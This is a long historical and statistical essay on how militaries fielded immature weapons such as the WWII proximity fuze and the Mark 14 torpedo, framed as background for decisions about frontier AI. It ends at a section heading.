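# Wartime Fielding of Immature Military Technologies and What It Suggests for Frontier AI

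## What an immature weapon is and how reliability is established

Armed forces at war have often issued new devices to their troops before anyone knew how well they would work in battle. Examples include radar sets, torpedoes, proximity fuzes, jet fighters and anti-missile batteries. Some proved useful within months, but others killed people on their own side for years. Governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the older cases provide much of the evidence about how such choices turn out.

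In these cases, a technology is immature if a force uses it in combat before tests under realistic conditions have shown how often and in what ways it fails. Fielding means issuing a system to forces for use in operations. Immaturity depends more on what the force knows about a weapon than on how good the weapon is. A crude rocket that misfires one time in five is mature if its crews know that rate and plan around it. A brilliant design is still immature if nobody has fired it outside a proving ground. Procurement officials use the word more narrowly. The Pentagon's *Technology Readiness Assessment Deskbook* warns against starting full engineering development with technology that nobody has yet demonstrated in a relevant environment, because this leads to extra cost and late delivery, which are less serious than the consequences of using immature technology in combat.

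### Three kinds of immaturity

A new field radio may go dead every ten hours because a solder joint cracks. That is a failure of the device, and if the factory knows about the joint, it can ship spares while it changes the design. Or the makers may not know why the radio goes dead, because soldiers leave the dead sets in a ditch. Or the radio may work perfectly, but the users don't know how to make use of it. The company commander keeps it in a truck because nobody has worked out who should talk to whom.

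A force can suffer from all three at once, but each needs a different remedy. The bad joint needs engineering, the uninformed factory needs testing and honest reports, and the radio in the truck needs training and organisation. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, also separates some of these questions. One of its scales covers whether a technology has been proven under mission conditions, another whether the people who fight are willing and able to adopt it, and a third whether industry can make it in quantity.

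Ignorance among the makers is usually the most dangerous of these conditions, because it stops anyone from fixing the others. It is worst when a failure is silent, meaning that the user cannot recognise it from what the system shows. A soldier can tell when his radio is dead, but if his gunsight points two degrees off, he may blame his own aim. Detection time, the period between a fault's first effect in use and its recognition by people who can correct it, accounts for much of the difference between a short embarrassment and a long disaster.

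### Laboratory tests, operational tests and readiness levels

A laboratory or factory test puts a device, or a part of it, through conditions that engineers choose and control. It is cheap to repeat and useful for finding the causes of failures. An operational test is a trial by ordinary users under conditions close to combat. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 139* defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The choice of users matters because a designer who knows that a switch sticks will press it twice without thinking, and so miss a problem that a tired nineteen-year-old would run into.

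The same statute sets up a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation who is independent of the officials responsible for buying weapons, presumably because people who have spent ten years on a programme are poor judges of it. The director may take his views to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), a manual from the Pentagon's training school for procurement staff, says that he must report on a major programme before it goes beyond low-rate production. The report must state whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the item is effective, suitable and survivable in combat.

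Early laboratory tests can give a much longer average time between failures than later field tests of the same system, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), an expert panel's review of Pentagon practice. Planners try to allow for this gap. In a typical planning curve that the panel reproduces, the designers aim for 90 hours between failures by the end of developmental testing, expect 81 in the operational test, and need 65 to meet the requirement. This ten per cent allowance is modest, and it assumes that the earlier tests resembled the later ones. In the panel's example of tests that differ, engineers test a system in the cold, fix the faults they find, and then test it in the heat, where its reliability goes down although it has fewer faults than before.

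Officials summarise this progress with technology readiness levels, a scale from one to nine. In the 2020 *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, level 1 generally represents paper studies, laboratory demonstrations come around level 4, and level 9 is a finished product that has worked in its intended environment. The Department of Defense (2010) describes level 6 as a prototype demonstration in a relevant environment and level 7 as one in an operational environment. GAO wants a technology to reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before product development starts.

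The scale helps keep programmes from depending on technology unproven outside the laboratory, but it doesn't measure failure rates. GAO states that such an assessment does not assign a level of risk or establish whether a system will meet its performance goals. Two missiles can both be at level 8 even if one fails in one shot out of fifty and the other in one out of three. Measuring that difference requires counting failures over repeated trials.

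### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a fuze has gone off correctly n times in a row. How bad could it still be? If its true failure rate is p, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to fellow surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1% (0.99% by the exact formula), and a single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. After 10 clean trials the bound is 30% by the rule and 26% by the exact formula,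 so the US Navy's torpedo tests of 1926, which amounted to a handful of live shots, could not have established much even if every shot had succeeded. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean trials, which is feasible for fuzes but ruinously expensive for torpedoes.

The figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, so it is a poor estimate of the rate itself. A fuze with 300 successes and no failures may well fail only one time in ten thousand. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, and that comparing one option's upper bound with another's measured rate is misleading. A new torpedo that has worked in all ten of its test shots has an upper bound of about 26%, and an old one with a long record may have a measured failure rate of 15%, but those two numbers don't show that the old one is better.

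More important for the historical cases, the bound holds only for conditions like those of the test. Three hundred shots in warm, calm water leave the failure rate in cold, rough water almost unknown. The trials must also be independent. The National Research Council observes that a piece of code gives the same response every time it receives the same task, and that the randomness comes from which tasks it receives in use. Running such a program 300 times on one scenario is therefore closer to one trial than to 300.

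### How reliability grows

Most new devices have failures early on, and the interesting question is how fast they improve. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for programme managers, defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function for a specified period under stated conditions. Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find, explain and fix its failures.

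In 1964, J. T. Duane noticed a pattern in test records of aircraft accessories. The cumulative mean time between failures is the total hours of testing divided by the total number of failures so far. Under Duane's model, it rises as T^α, where T is total test time and α is the growth rate. If a device fails ten times in its first 100 hours, its cumulative mean is 10 hours. If α is 0.4, the mean at 1,000 hours will be 10 × 10^0.4, or about 25 hours.

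The cumulative mean time between failures understates the device's current reliability because it includes early failures whose causes have been removed. Dividing it by (1 − α) gives the current mean time between failures.

| Test hours | Failures so far | Cumulative mean (hours) | Mean for the device as it now stands (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 158 | 63 | 105 |

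Improvement is slow. At α = 0.4, doubling the mean takes between five and six times as much testing. It also requires failures, thirty of them between the first row and the second. If those failures happen in aircraft engines over enemy territory rather than in a laboratory, thirty crews may be lost.

Growth rates vary widely. Duane thought 0.5 would work for everything, but the Department of Defense handbook calls that unrealistic. In its historical data, systems that run continuously average 0.34 and range from 0.23 to 0.53, while one-shot weapons such as missiles range from 0.27 to 0.64. For continuous systems, ten times the testing raises the cumulative mean time between failures by a factor of 1.7 at the lowest growth rate and 3.4 at the highest.

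T^α is not a law of nature, because hours of operation make a machine more reliable only if the faults they reveal are fixed. In the handbook's description of this process, someone discovers a way the device fails and reports it, engineers find the root cause and propose a correction, and management approves the correction and carries it out. If any step is missing, α is zero and the device is as unreliable in its thousandth hour as in its first. In practice, reliability also improves in jumps, when fixes go in, and the largest gains tend to come early because the most common faults show up first.

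Reliability also has a ceiling, which depends on management as much as on engineering. Let s be the share of the original failure rate that comes from faults the makers will fix, and d the average fraction by which a fix reduces its fault's failure rate. The best mean time the device can reach is its starting value divided by (1 − s × d). Suppose nobody fixes anything in the first 100 hours, so that the device in the table starts at 10 hours. If its makers will address 90% of the failure rate, and their fixes are 70% effective, the ceiling is 10 / 0.37, or 27 hours. On those assumptions, the device cannot reach the 42 hours projected in the table after 1,000 hours of testing, even though a growth rate of 0.4 may look ordinary.

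For this reason, nobody should extend the curve far. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* (Jones, 2022), a NASA conference paper, points out that growth normally stops at some point and leaves a steady rate of rare or uncorrected failures. The National Research Council panel accepts the models for planning tests and, with checks on their assumptions, for tracking progress. It does not support using them for forecasting without a comprehensive validation, which it expects they would usually fail beyond the very near future. The last row of the table is therefore a calculation, not a forecast. For the wartime cases, this report uses the model to examine whether the steps from failure to fix were in place and how long each one took.

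### What war changes

Peacetime testing rests on the assumption that delay does little harm. In war, people die while engineers run trials, so a commander may reasonably field a weapon before testing is complete. In the 1991 Gulf War, Air Force programme offices sent systems that were still in development to the theatre. Schoonover (1994), in *Accelerated Air Force Acquisition Processes*, found that some of the most successful of these efforts had contractor staff nearby, including at the deployed location, where they repaired and modified equipment and helped train its operators. In terms of the growth model, the people who could fix faults were working alongside the people who found them.

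The haste also caused problems. Parts for systems that were not yet on any stock list had to be tracked by hand. The managers of J-STARS, a radar surveillance aircraft, had to renegotiate price and schedule because their few prototypes had been sent to the war. Schoonover attributes another programme's significant problems directly to its inconsistent use of software documentation and test standards. The command under study sponsored Schoonover's research, which is a reason to give the complaints more weight than the praise.

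The law allows this kind of haste. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4172*, a covered system may not go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired realistic munitions at it, but the President may suspend any provision of the section in time of war or mobilisation. Secrecy reduces testing further. It limits how many people can see a device and notice its faults, and it discourages realistic trials where an enemy could watch.

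Combat, however, supplies far more trials than any test range can. A fault that strikes one shot in a hundred has an 82% chance of staying hidden through a test of twenty shots, but it will appear about a hundred times in the first ten thousand shots of a campaign. Even then, people may not learn from the failures, because the evidence may be at the bottom of the sea, the witness may be dead, or the report may go to the officer who approved the design. The enemy also changes the conditions on purpose through countermeasures, which are anything it does to make a system fail or lose its value. A good countermeasure can undo years of reliability growth, because reliability under the old conditions becomes weak evidence of reliability under the new ones.

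### How to judge whether a gamble paid

A weapon that fails often can still be worth using. A new bomb that works half the time, and destroys the target when it works, is better than an old one that always explodes but hits the target one time in twenty. A new weapon should be compared with whatever the force would otherwise have used, not with a perfect weapon or no weapon. Congress moved some way towards this in 2017 by allowing the services to report how a new item performed in operational tests relative to comparable older ones, where the data exist.

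One then has to subtract several things from the gain over the alternative: the money and skilled labour the project took from other work, any delay it caused elsewhere, and the harm it did to its own side, including friendly fire (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces). The result also depends on the date of the assessment, because a weapon may be a net loss in its first year and well worth having in its third. The later total must still include what happened to the men who carried the weapon in the first year. Whether a force should field a weapon at once or wait for more tests is a further calculation, which needs an estimate of what waiting would have gained.

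The historical record is biased towards successes, because they attract the memoirs and museum displays. This bias can persist even when researchers try to avoid it. To learn what had made new Army technology succeed in the Gulf War, *Lessons from Army System Developments* (Lucas and Rhoades, 2004) asked the directors of the Army's development centres to nominate systems that troops had first used successfully there. It also asked for failures, but received relatively few. Thirteen of its fifteen cases were successes, and it acknowledged that two failures were too few for quantitative analysis.

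A deeper problem with the design is that the two failures were systems that never completed development. A system that reached the battlefield and failed there fitted neither request, yet a commander deciding whether to field something early most needs to know about that outcome.

Adding more famous cases does not fix this, and we could learn little about the odds of success from a small set even if it were chosen at random. Four successes in eight independent cases would give a 95% interval for the success rate of about 16% to 84%. Wartime projects, such as a fuze and a codebreaking machine, are also too different for a common rate to mean much. The cases can still show how particular faults were discovered or stayed hidden, and what was spent or lost in finding them.

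## The proximity fuze, tested and mass-produced at the same time

The proximity fuze was a radio set that fit in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell and detonated the shell when it passed close to an aircraft. The US Navy started production in early 1942, when only about half of the test fuzes worked. Even the improved models failed 20% to 30% of the time when new. The fuze was still a great success, partly because its makers tested it constantly and partly because a single failure did little harm.

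### Why time-fuzed shells usually missed

Hitting a fast aircraft with a single shell at long range was mostly luck, so heavy anti-aircraft guns relied on near misses. A 5-inch naval shell could bring down an aircraft from 60 or 70 feet away if it burst at the right moment. Before 1943, a clockwork fuze timed the burst. The ship's fire-control team predicted where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived and calculated the shell's flight time. The gun crew then set the fuze to that time before firing.

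Rowland and Boyd (1953), in *VT Fuzes*, a chapter of the Navy's history of its Bureau of Ordnance, explain why this so often failed. ("VT" stood for "variable time", a deliberately vague cover name.) The clockwork was accurate to a few hundredths of a second, but the fuze setting depended on the range to the aircraft, and measuring range was the weakest part of naval fire control before radar. Even when the range was right, a shell could burst at the wrong time because fuzes varied slightly in manufacture, men under attack made mistakes in setting them, or the crew misjudged the delay between setting a fuze and firing the gun.

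A 5-inch shell left the gun at roughly 2,600 feet per second. At that speed, a timing error of a twentieth of a second moves the burst 130 feet, enough to put it well out of lethal range. Radar later gave crews an accurate range but did not correct the other errors. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) adds that faster aircraft left less time for the calculation and made the errors worse. Crews resorted to filling the sky with shells, which became less effective as attackers came in from more directions.

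### A radio set in the nose of a shell

The proximity fuze removed the need to predict the moment of the burst. A small transmitter in the fuze, the oscillator, sent out a continuous radio wave, with the body of the shell as its aerial. A nearby aircraft reflected part of the wave. Because the shell and the aircraft were approaching each other, the reflection came back at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect), and the two waves combined in the fuze's circuit to produce a slow beat. The frequency of the beat is

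f = 2v cos θ / λ,

where v is the relative speed, λ is the wavelength, and θ is the angle between the shell's path and the line to the target. With a wavelength of 3 metres and a relative speed of 600 metres per second, the beat is 400 cycles per second when the target is straight ahead. An amplifier strengthened the beat. When it was strong enough, usually within about 70 feet of the target, it triggered a thyratron, a gas-filled valve that acts as a switch. The thyratron released the charge stored in a capacitor into an electric detonator, and the shell exploded.

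The direction of the target mattered as much as its distance, because a shell throws most of its fragments sideways and would waste them if it burst with the aircraft straight ahead. *Radio Proximity Fuze Design* (Hinman and Brunetti, 1946) describes how designers dealt with this in the sister programme for bombs and rockets. As the shell draws level with the aircraft, cos θ falls towards zero, and so does the beat frequency. The best moment to burst is when the aircraft is still 15 to 30 degrees forward of a right angle to the shell's path, which in the example above means a beat of roughly 100 to 200 cycles per second. Designers tuned the amplifier to the right band so that the fuze was most sensitive at the angle where the fragments would hit.

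All of this had to fit into the space of a pint milk bottle and survive an acceleration 20,000 times that of gravity, then spinning at about 500 rotations a second. Many engineers expected the glass vacuum tubes to shatter. Their small size helped because, as Hinman and Brunetti point out, a part's weight varies with the cube of its length and the area supporting it with the square, so a part one-tenth the size can withstand ten times the acceleration. The designers started with tubes made for hearing aids, strengthened the electrodes, and embedded the glass in a protective filling.

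The first fuzes used dry batteries, which lasted as little as three months in the South Pacific. The replacement battery could be stored without running down because a glass capsule kept its liquid electrolyte away from the plates until the shell was fired. The shock of firing broke the capsule, the shell's spin drove the liquid between the plates, and the battery was live by the time the shell had gone four or five hundred yards.

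The gun crew also needed protection from its own shells. In the first model, a clockwork device disabled the fuze for the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after firing. Later models used a mercury switch, in which a pool of mercury short-circuited the detonator until the shell's spin forced the mercury out through a porous wall. A fuze dropped on the deck therefore could not go off.

### Section T and the decision to produce

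British scientists were working on proximity fuzes for bombs and rockets by 1939. In September 1940 a mission under Sir Henry Tizard described their progress to American researchers, who adopted the British radio circuit as a starting point. According to *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes* (Dilley 1950, Naval Historical Center), the British thought nobody could make such a fuze rugged enough to be fired from a gun, at least during the war.

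The Americans had already started work on the fuze. In August 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a new government body for military science, set up a group to develop it and chose Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution, to lead it. The group was called Section T, for Tuve. In 1942 it moved to Johns Hopkins University and became the Applied Physics Laboratory.

Section T's researchers learned mainly by breaking things. They dropped valves on concrete and spun them in centrifuges. They made a gun from gas pipe and fired it straight up from a farmyard so that the shells would fall back into the field, then dug them out to see what had broken. By the end of April 1941 they could hear an oscillator transmitting throughout a shell's flight, and by September a complete fuze had worked at the end of a flight. In the next trials, at the Navy's proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia,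 many shells burst too early. The researchers traced much of the trouble to an oscillator valve with two filaments, whose vibrations combined to make noise within the amplifier's band, so they switched to a valve with one filament.

On 29 January 1942, gunners at Dahlgren fired standard 5-inch shells fitted with fuzes from a pilot assembly line. After a five-mile flight, 52% of the fuzes burst on approaching the water, according to Rowland and Boyd (Dilley has "slightly better than 50%"). The Bureau of Ordnance had set its acceptance standard at 50%, far below the usual level, because it thought a fuze that worked half the time would still be much better than a clockwork one. It told the Crosley Corporation, a manufacturer in Cincinnati, to begin pilot production at once. Tuve took a similar view. According to HistoryNet, one of the rules he posted on the laboratory's walls was "Shoot at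 an 80 percent job; we can't afford perfection."

The January trial was weak evidence for two reasons. If the group consisted of fifty shells, for instance, a result of 52% would be compatible with a true rate between about 38% and 66%. More seriously, the sea is a much larger and flatter reflector than an aircraft. Many people doubted that the shell would burst in the right place relative to an aircraft, so in April Section T hung a full-sized aircraft from a balloon at Parris Island and fired at it. The bursts came slightly late, which the researchers attributed to the black powder they had used in place of the normal explosive. By then the bureau had committed more than $50 million to the fuze without a trial against a real target.

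A few months later factory-made fuzes scored 70%, and on 12 August 1942 the new cruiser USS *Cleveland*, with Howeth aboard, tried them against radio-controlled aircraft in Chesapeake Bay. This was close to a true operational test, because about nine-tenths of the gun crews were new recruits on their first ship and the controllers put the drones through every evasive manoeuvre they could. The Navy had planned more than one day of firing, but the ship destroyed all three drones on the first day with four bursts. According to a recent essay on NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, nobody had ever hit one of that squadron's drones before. Three targets were too few to measure a failure rate, but they were enough to show a large improvement over existing shells, which hardly ever hit.

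The bureau therefore built up factories on the basis of shots at water, long before it risked any crews. No ship went into battle with the fuze until after the *Cleveland* drone trial. Because the factories were ready, the first 5,000 rounds were on their way to the Pacific three months after the trial. If the trial had failed, the Navy would have lost tens of millions of dollars and some scarce manufacturing capacity.

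### Sampling the factories' output

Production averaged 500 fuzes a day in October 1942, its first full month. The depot at Mare Island, California, fitted them into shells and sent ten per cent of each day's consignment back across the country to Dahlgren for test firing, according to *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962), the laboratory's own history. The bureau that ordered these tests was then also issuing torpedoes that it had hardly test-fired with live warheads.

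A day's sample of fifty fuzes is enough to reveal a large drop in reliability. If 70% of fuzes normally work, the daily result will usually fall between 57% and 83%, so a drop to 50% would probably stand out at once, while a drop to 65% would take a couple of weeks of samples to establish. Test firing increased with production. Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History* gives an average of 600 rounds a week in 1942 and 2,375 a week in 1945. The factories made 22 million fuzes, of which about 1.8 million went to testing.

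The laboratory inspected plants and shut down several whose components were not good enough, according to Defense Media Network's *The Creation of the Proximity Fuze*. Valves caused the most trouble. Tuve described five valve manufacturers in a letter of September 1944, reprinted in the laboratory's history. All five had designed valves that survived being fired from a gun, so a laboratory test of the designs would have passed them all. But only Sylvania could make good valves in the numbers required. Of the others, one never got beyond laboratory production, two could not make valves fast enough, and one made two million valves so uneven in quality that Section T set them aside and stopped production.

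The contracts were also unusual in that the Navy paid for every fuze that met its specification, even if the batch later performed badly, because nobody could write a specification that guaranteed a working fuze. Section T took responsibility for quality. Manufacturers therefore had less reason to hide faults, but also less reason to prevent them. Design continued during production, with pilot lines running beside the main ones. Section T's supervisors and the companies' engineers often quarrelled.

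Some faults still got through, as Dilley acknowledges. A safety device for British guns passed its tests but failed to operate in the shells because the testers had spun it faster than those guns did. A wax filling that held parts firmly in cold weather softened in the heat. Air friction melted a soldered joint in the nose, and the same fault recurred in a different model in 1944. At sea, reflections from waves triggered fuzes early when ships fired at low-flying torpedo bombers. Weekly firings at a proving ground could not reveal this problem because it depended on aiming low over rough water. The Navy did not deliver fuzes with a circuit to suppress this early triggering until May 1944, about a year and a half after the first deliveries.

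### How much the fuze improved naval gunfire

Dilley was one of three scientists from the laboratory who took naval commissions and escorted the first shipment to the Pacific. The shells went to two aircraft carriers and the cruiser USS *Helena*, and their crews began training immediately. On 5 January 1943, four Japanese dive bombers attacked a task force near Guadalcanal, and the *Helena* shot one down with its second salvo. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of the shipment, wrote that this took two rounds, while Carnegie Science gives the number as five. Both numbers are far below the later average of several hundred rounds per aircraft, so luck as well as the new shells helped the *Helena*.

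The figures for the whole year are more informative. Rowland and Boyd report that the Navy fired 36,370 five-inch anti-aircraft rounds in 1943. About 9,100 of them, or 25%, carried the proximity fuze, and these received credit for 51% of the kills. The ratio of kills per round is therefore

(0.51 / 9,100) ÷ (0.49 / 27,270) ≈ 3.1.

One proximity-fuzed shell was about as effective as three clockwork-fuzed ones, if the comparison is fair. With 100 kills in total, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 4.6 because of chance alone, even if every kill had been attributed to the right shell. Attribution was often guesswork because so many guns were firing at once.

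The Navy sent early fuzes to ships that it expected to see action soon, rather than assigning them at random, and those ships may have had better radar or more practised crews. Gunners with only a few of the new shells might have saved them for targets at good range and used clockwork shells for the rest. Arleigh Burke, who commanded destroyers in the Solomon Islands, recalled that time-fuzed shells at night were good for little except harassing the enemy. Every round fired for that purpose counts against the clockwork fuze in the 1943 ratio. The trouble with waves would have had the opposite effect, making the proximity fuze look worse than it was against higher targets.

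Later figures confirm that the target made a large difference. An older NavWeaps page gives two sets of estimates for 5-inch guns, one for October 1944 to January 1945 and one for fast carrier groups from October 1944 to March 1945.

| Estimate and type of attack | Time-fuzed rounds per aircraft | Proximity-fuzed rounds per aircraft | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 1945, kamikaze | 1,162 | 310 | 3.7 |
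| To January 1945, other | 960 | 624 | 1.5 |
| Carrier groups to March 1945, kamikaze | 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Carrier groups to March 1945, other | 1,000 | 550 | 1.8 |

A kamikaze flew straight at the ship, so its range changed quickly and the setting on a clockwork fuze was soon out of date. The proximity fuze should therefore have had its greatest advantage against these attacks. William O'Neil, chief scientist of the Center for Naval Analyses, supplied the carrier figures and considered them sounder than the others, but he warned that he "would not bet the farm" on any of them. The proximity fuze was clearly better, probably by a factor of 1.5 to 5 depending on the attack. The average of about three, which Dilley's report also gives, applies only to the mix of ships and targets from which it was calculated.

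### The guns against the flying bombs

In the summer of 1944, Germany launched V-1 flying bombs at London. In mid-July the defenders moved about 500 heavy guns to the Channel coast, where they could fire out to sea without endangering their own fighters. Over the last four weeks of the main attack, the coastal guns destroyed 24%, then 46%, 67%, and 79% of the bombs they engaged, according to figures reproduced by HistoryNet from Ralph Baldwin, one of the fuze's developers. Popular accounts often attribute the whole rise to the fuze.

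Other things changed as well. General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, reported in The London Gazette that radar that followed a target automatically first saw action in this battle, on American SCR-584 sets. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, the overall commander, wrote in The London Gazette that he had planned to replace some British guns and their mechanical predictors (machines that calculated where to aim) with 128 American guns that had electrical predictors and the new radar. The target suited this equipment because, as Hill (1948) observed in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command*, a missile without a crew could hardly evade. The gun crews also had a month of daily practice from their new positions against identical targets.

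A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement may have come from the fuze. If lethal bursts occur independently, a kill rate of 24% corresponds to an average of −ln(0.76), or 0.27, lethal bursts per bomb, and a rate of 79% to −ln(0.21), or 1.56. The guns therefore became 5.7 times as effective against each bomb. The calculation also assumes that all the shells in the first week had clockwork fuzes and all those in the last week had proximity fuzes. If the fuze made the guns 3.1 times as effective, as at sea in 1943, everything else together contributed a factor of about 1.8. If the fuze's factor was only 1.8, as against ordinary attacks on the carriers, the rest contributed 3.2. If it was 5.0, the fuze accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

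The fuze's share of the rise was smaller than this if, as seems likely, some first-week shells already carried it. The defence of Antwerp that autumn offers a more direct comparison. Rowland and Boyd report that batteries there doubled and then tripled their results with time-fuzed shells, although the number of guns firing the new fuze was also growing. It is therefore plausible that the fuze improved results by a factor of two or three, and that radar, predictors and practice account for the rest of the rise.

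Credit cannot be divided exactly among the improvements, because each made the others more effective. A proximity fuze does nothing for a shell that passes 200 feet from its target, so better aiming made each fuze more useful. The fuze also made better aiming more useful, because a shell that passed close to its target no longer relied on a timer to burst at the right moment.

### Why a fuze that often failed was still worth firing

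Mechanical time fuzes worked about 90% to 95% of the time, according to the older NavWeaps page, so the Navy was replacing a reliable device with an unreliable one. But even a time fuze that worked could burst the shell too far from the target to damage it.

The 1943 figures allow a rough estimate of how unreliable the new fuze could have been and still been worth using. If 70% of fuzes worked in the fighting behind those figures, then with a ratio of 3.1 the two kinds of shell would have been equally good if only 23% had worked. With the lowest ratio in the table, the break-even point is about 46%. The bureau's minimum of 50% is above both, although nobody could have done this calculation in January 1942.

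A dud wasted one shell, and the gun fired again a few seconds later. By 1945 a fuze cost $18. If half the fuzes were duds and they failed independently, the chance that five in a row would fail would be about 3%. Duds fell into the sea, where the enemy could not recover them. Commanders at first banned the fuze over land to keep duds out of enemy hands. Ships also kept their clockwork shells and lighter guns, so they never relied on the new fuze alone.

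This argument assumes that fuzes fail independently of one another. If half the ships had received only good fuzes and the other half only bad ones, the average would still be 50%, but half the ships would have had no working proximity fuzes. Old batteries, a poor batch of valves or a rough sea could each make many fuzes fail together. Daily samples from the factories protected the fleet against bad batches, but they couldn't show what several months in a hot magazine would do. Deterioration in storage remained the Navy fuzes' main weakness even after the new battery was introduced, because moisture got into the capacitors.

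A shell that burst too early could kill the gun crew. The bureau accepted one dud in two but allowed no more than one burst near the muzzle in a million rounds, according to *APL and the VT Fuze*. By the rule of three, gunners would have to fire about three million shells without such a burst to establish that rate, but the whole programme used only 1.8 million fuzes in testing. The laboratory therefore relied on the design and inspection of the safety parts. Its inspectors spun and timed samples of each day's mercury switches, then handled them roughly and X-rayed them.

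The fuze became riskier to use when armies began firing it on land, because an early burst that would have wasted a shell at sea could kill the infantry it was meant to support. Dilley reports that nothing could reliably prevent early bursts over friendly troops, and that the shells put the Army's own observation aircraft in constant danger.

The whole programme cost over $1 billion. Lyons's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* cites a claim that the work used about 25% of American electronics manufacturing capacity and 75% of the capacity for moulding plastics. Those factories could otherwise have made more radios and radar sets.

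## Torpedoes and rifles whose faults were denied

The Mark 14 torpedo was the main weapon of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. It ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all, and its contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. The Navy took about 21 months to find and correct these faults, and the Bureau of Ordnance spent much of that time blaming the submarines' crews. By late 1942 the same bureau was also test-firing proximity fuzes every day.

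### Why the torpedo ran too deep

A submarine's crew set a torpedo's running depth before firing it. The torpedo then held that depth by measuring the pressure of the water and adjusting its rudders. Pressure rises with depth, but it also varies along the skin of a moving body. Milford, writing in *The Submarine Review* in 1996, explains that the pressure at the nose is too high by an amount equivalent to an extra depth of

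h = v² / 2g,

where v is the torpedo's speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. At 45 knots this comes to about 88 feet. Further back, the pressure drops below that of still water at the same depth. The Mark 14's designers had moved the depth control towards the tail, into one of these low-pressure regions. If the pressure there was too low by only a tenth of h, the torpedo would settle about nine feet deeper than its setting. Because the error grows with the square of speed, it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

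The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, which designed and built torpedoes for the bureau, should have caught this. Its testers put a depth recorder in the torpedo's practice head, but the recorder also worked by pressure, and it sat at a point where the pressure was too low by almost the same amount. The torpedo therefore appeared to run at the right depth. Lowering the recorder into still water would not have exposed the error, which appeared only when water flowed past it. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which measured depth independently. But nets hung crookedly in a current, so when the nets and the recorder disagreed, the testers believed the recorder.

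Testing with practice heads failed to reveal another cause of deep running. These heads held a liquid that the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float and the Navy could reuse it. The bureau increased the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds without making the practice heads heavier to match, so torpedoes with real warheads were heavier in the nose than the ones Newport had tested.

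### How the exploder failed

The Mark 6 exploder's magnetic feature was supposed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where there was no armour. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a coil in the torpedo produced a voltage as it passed through the distorted field. When the voltage was high enough, a thyratron, the same kind of switch used in the proximity fuze, sent current to a solenoid that released the firing pins.

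The coil responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. This worked best where the Earth's field is steep, because there the horizontal disturbance changes most sharply close to the keel. At Newport the field slopes at about 60 degrees, according to Milford, but near the magnetic equator it is almost flat. An exploder that worked off Rhode Island could therefore behave quite differently in the south-west Pacific, but Newport had run most of its tests at one magnetic latitude.

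The exploder could also fire when the torpedo reached the edge of a ship's magnetic field, as much as 50 feet from the hull. The column of water looked like a hit through a periscope. Submariners believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau concluded from combat reports that no more than 2% did. Neither figure is reliable, because a captain who mistook an early explosion for a hit would have reported a success.

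For direct hits, the exploder had a mechanical trigger. The impact released a spring that drove the firing pins upwards, at right angles to the torpedo's path, into a percussion cap. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners and their supporters, a torpedo that hit squarely at high speed slowed at about 500 times the acceleration of gravity. This pressed the pins' mounting against its guides, causing 190 pounds of friction and sometimes bending the guides. The pins then hit the cap too weakly or missed it.

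The same firing mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo. The Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots, and because the forces on the mechanism rose with the square of the speed, they were about 1.9 times as great. A glancing blow caused less deceleration and usually set off the warhead, so the captains who aimed best, and hit the target squarely, got the most duds.

### How each fault hid the next

When a torpedo ran too far beneath a ship, its exploder was not put to the test, so faults in the exploder stayed hidden. After crews corrected the depth, many more torpedoes exploded early. After they switched off the magnetic feature, the torpedoes relied entirely on the contact trigger, which often jammed.

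An invented example shows why this was so confusing. Suppose that of 100 well-aimed torpedoes, 70 run too deep, 10 explode early, 12 are duds, and 8 work. If a crew corrects the depth and the other failure rates stay the same, about 33 will explode early, 40 will be duds, and 27 will work. The repair more than triples both the successes and the visible malfunctions, so a crew could easily conclude that the torpedoes had got worse.

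The faults sometimes cancelled out. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side might run underneath it and still do damage because the magnetic exploder worked. But early in 1942 the bureau suggested setting torpedoes to pass ten feet below the keel, and the depth error made them pass twenty feet below, where even a working exploder might not respond.

### Why peacetime tests missed the faults

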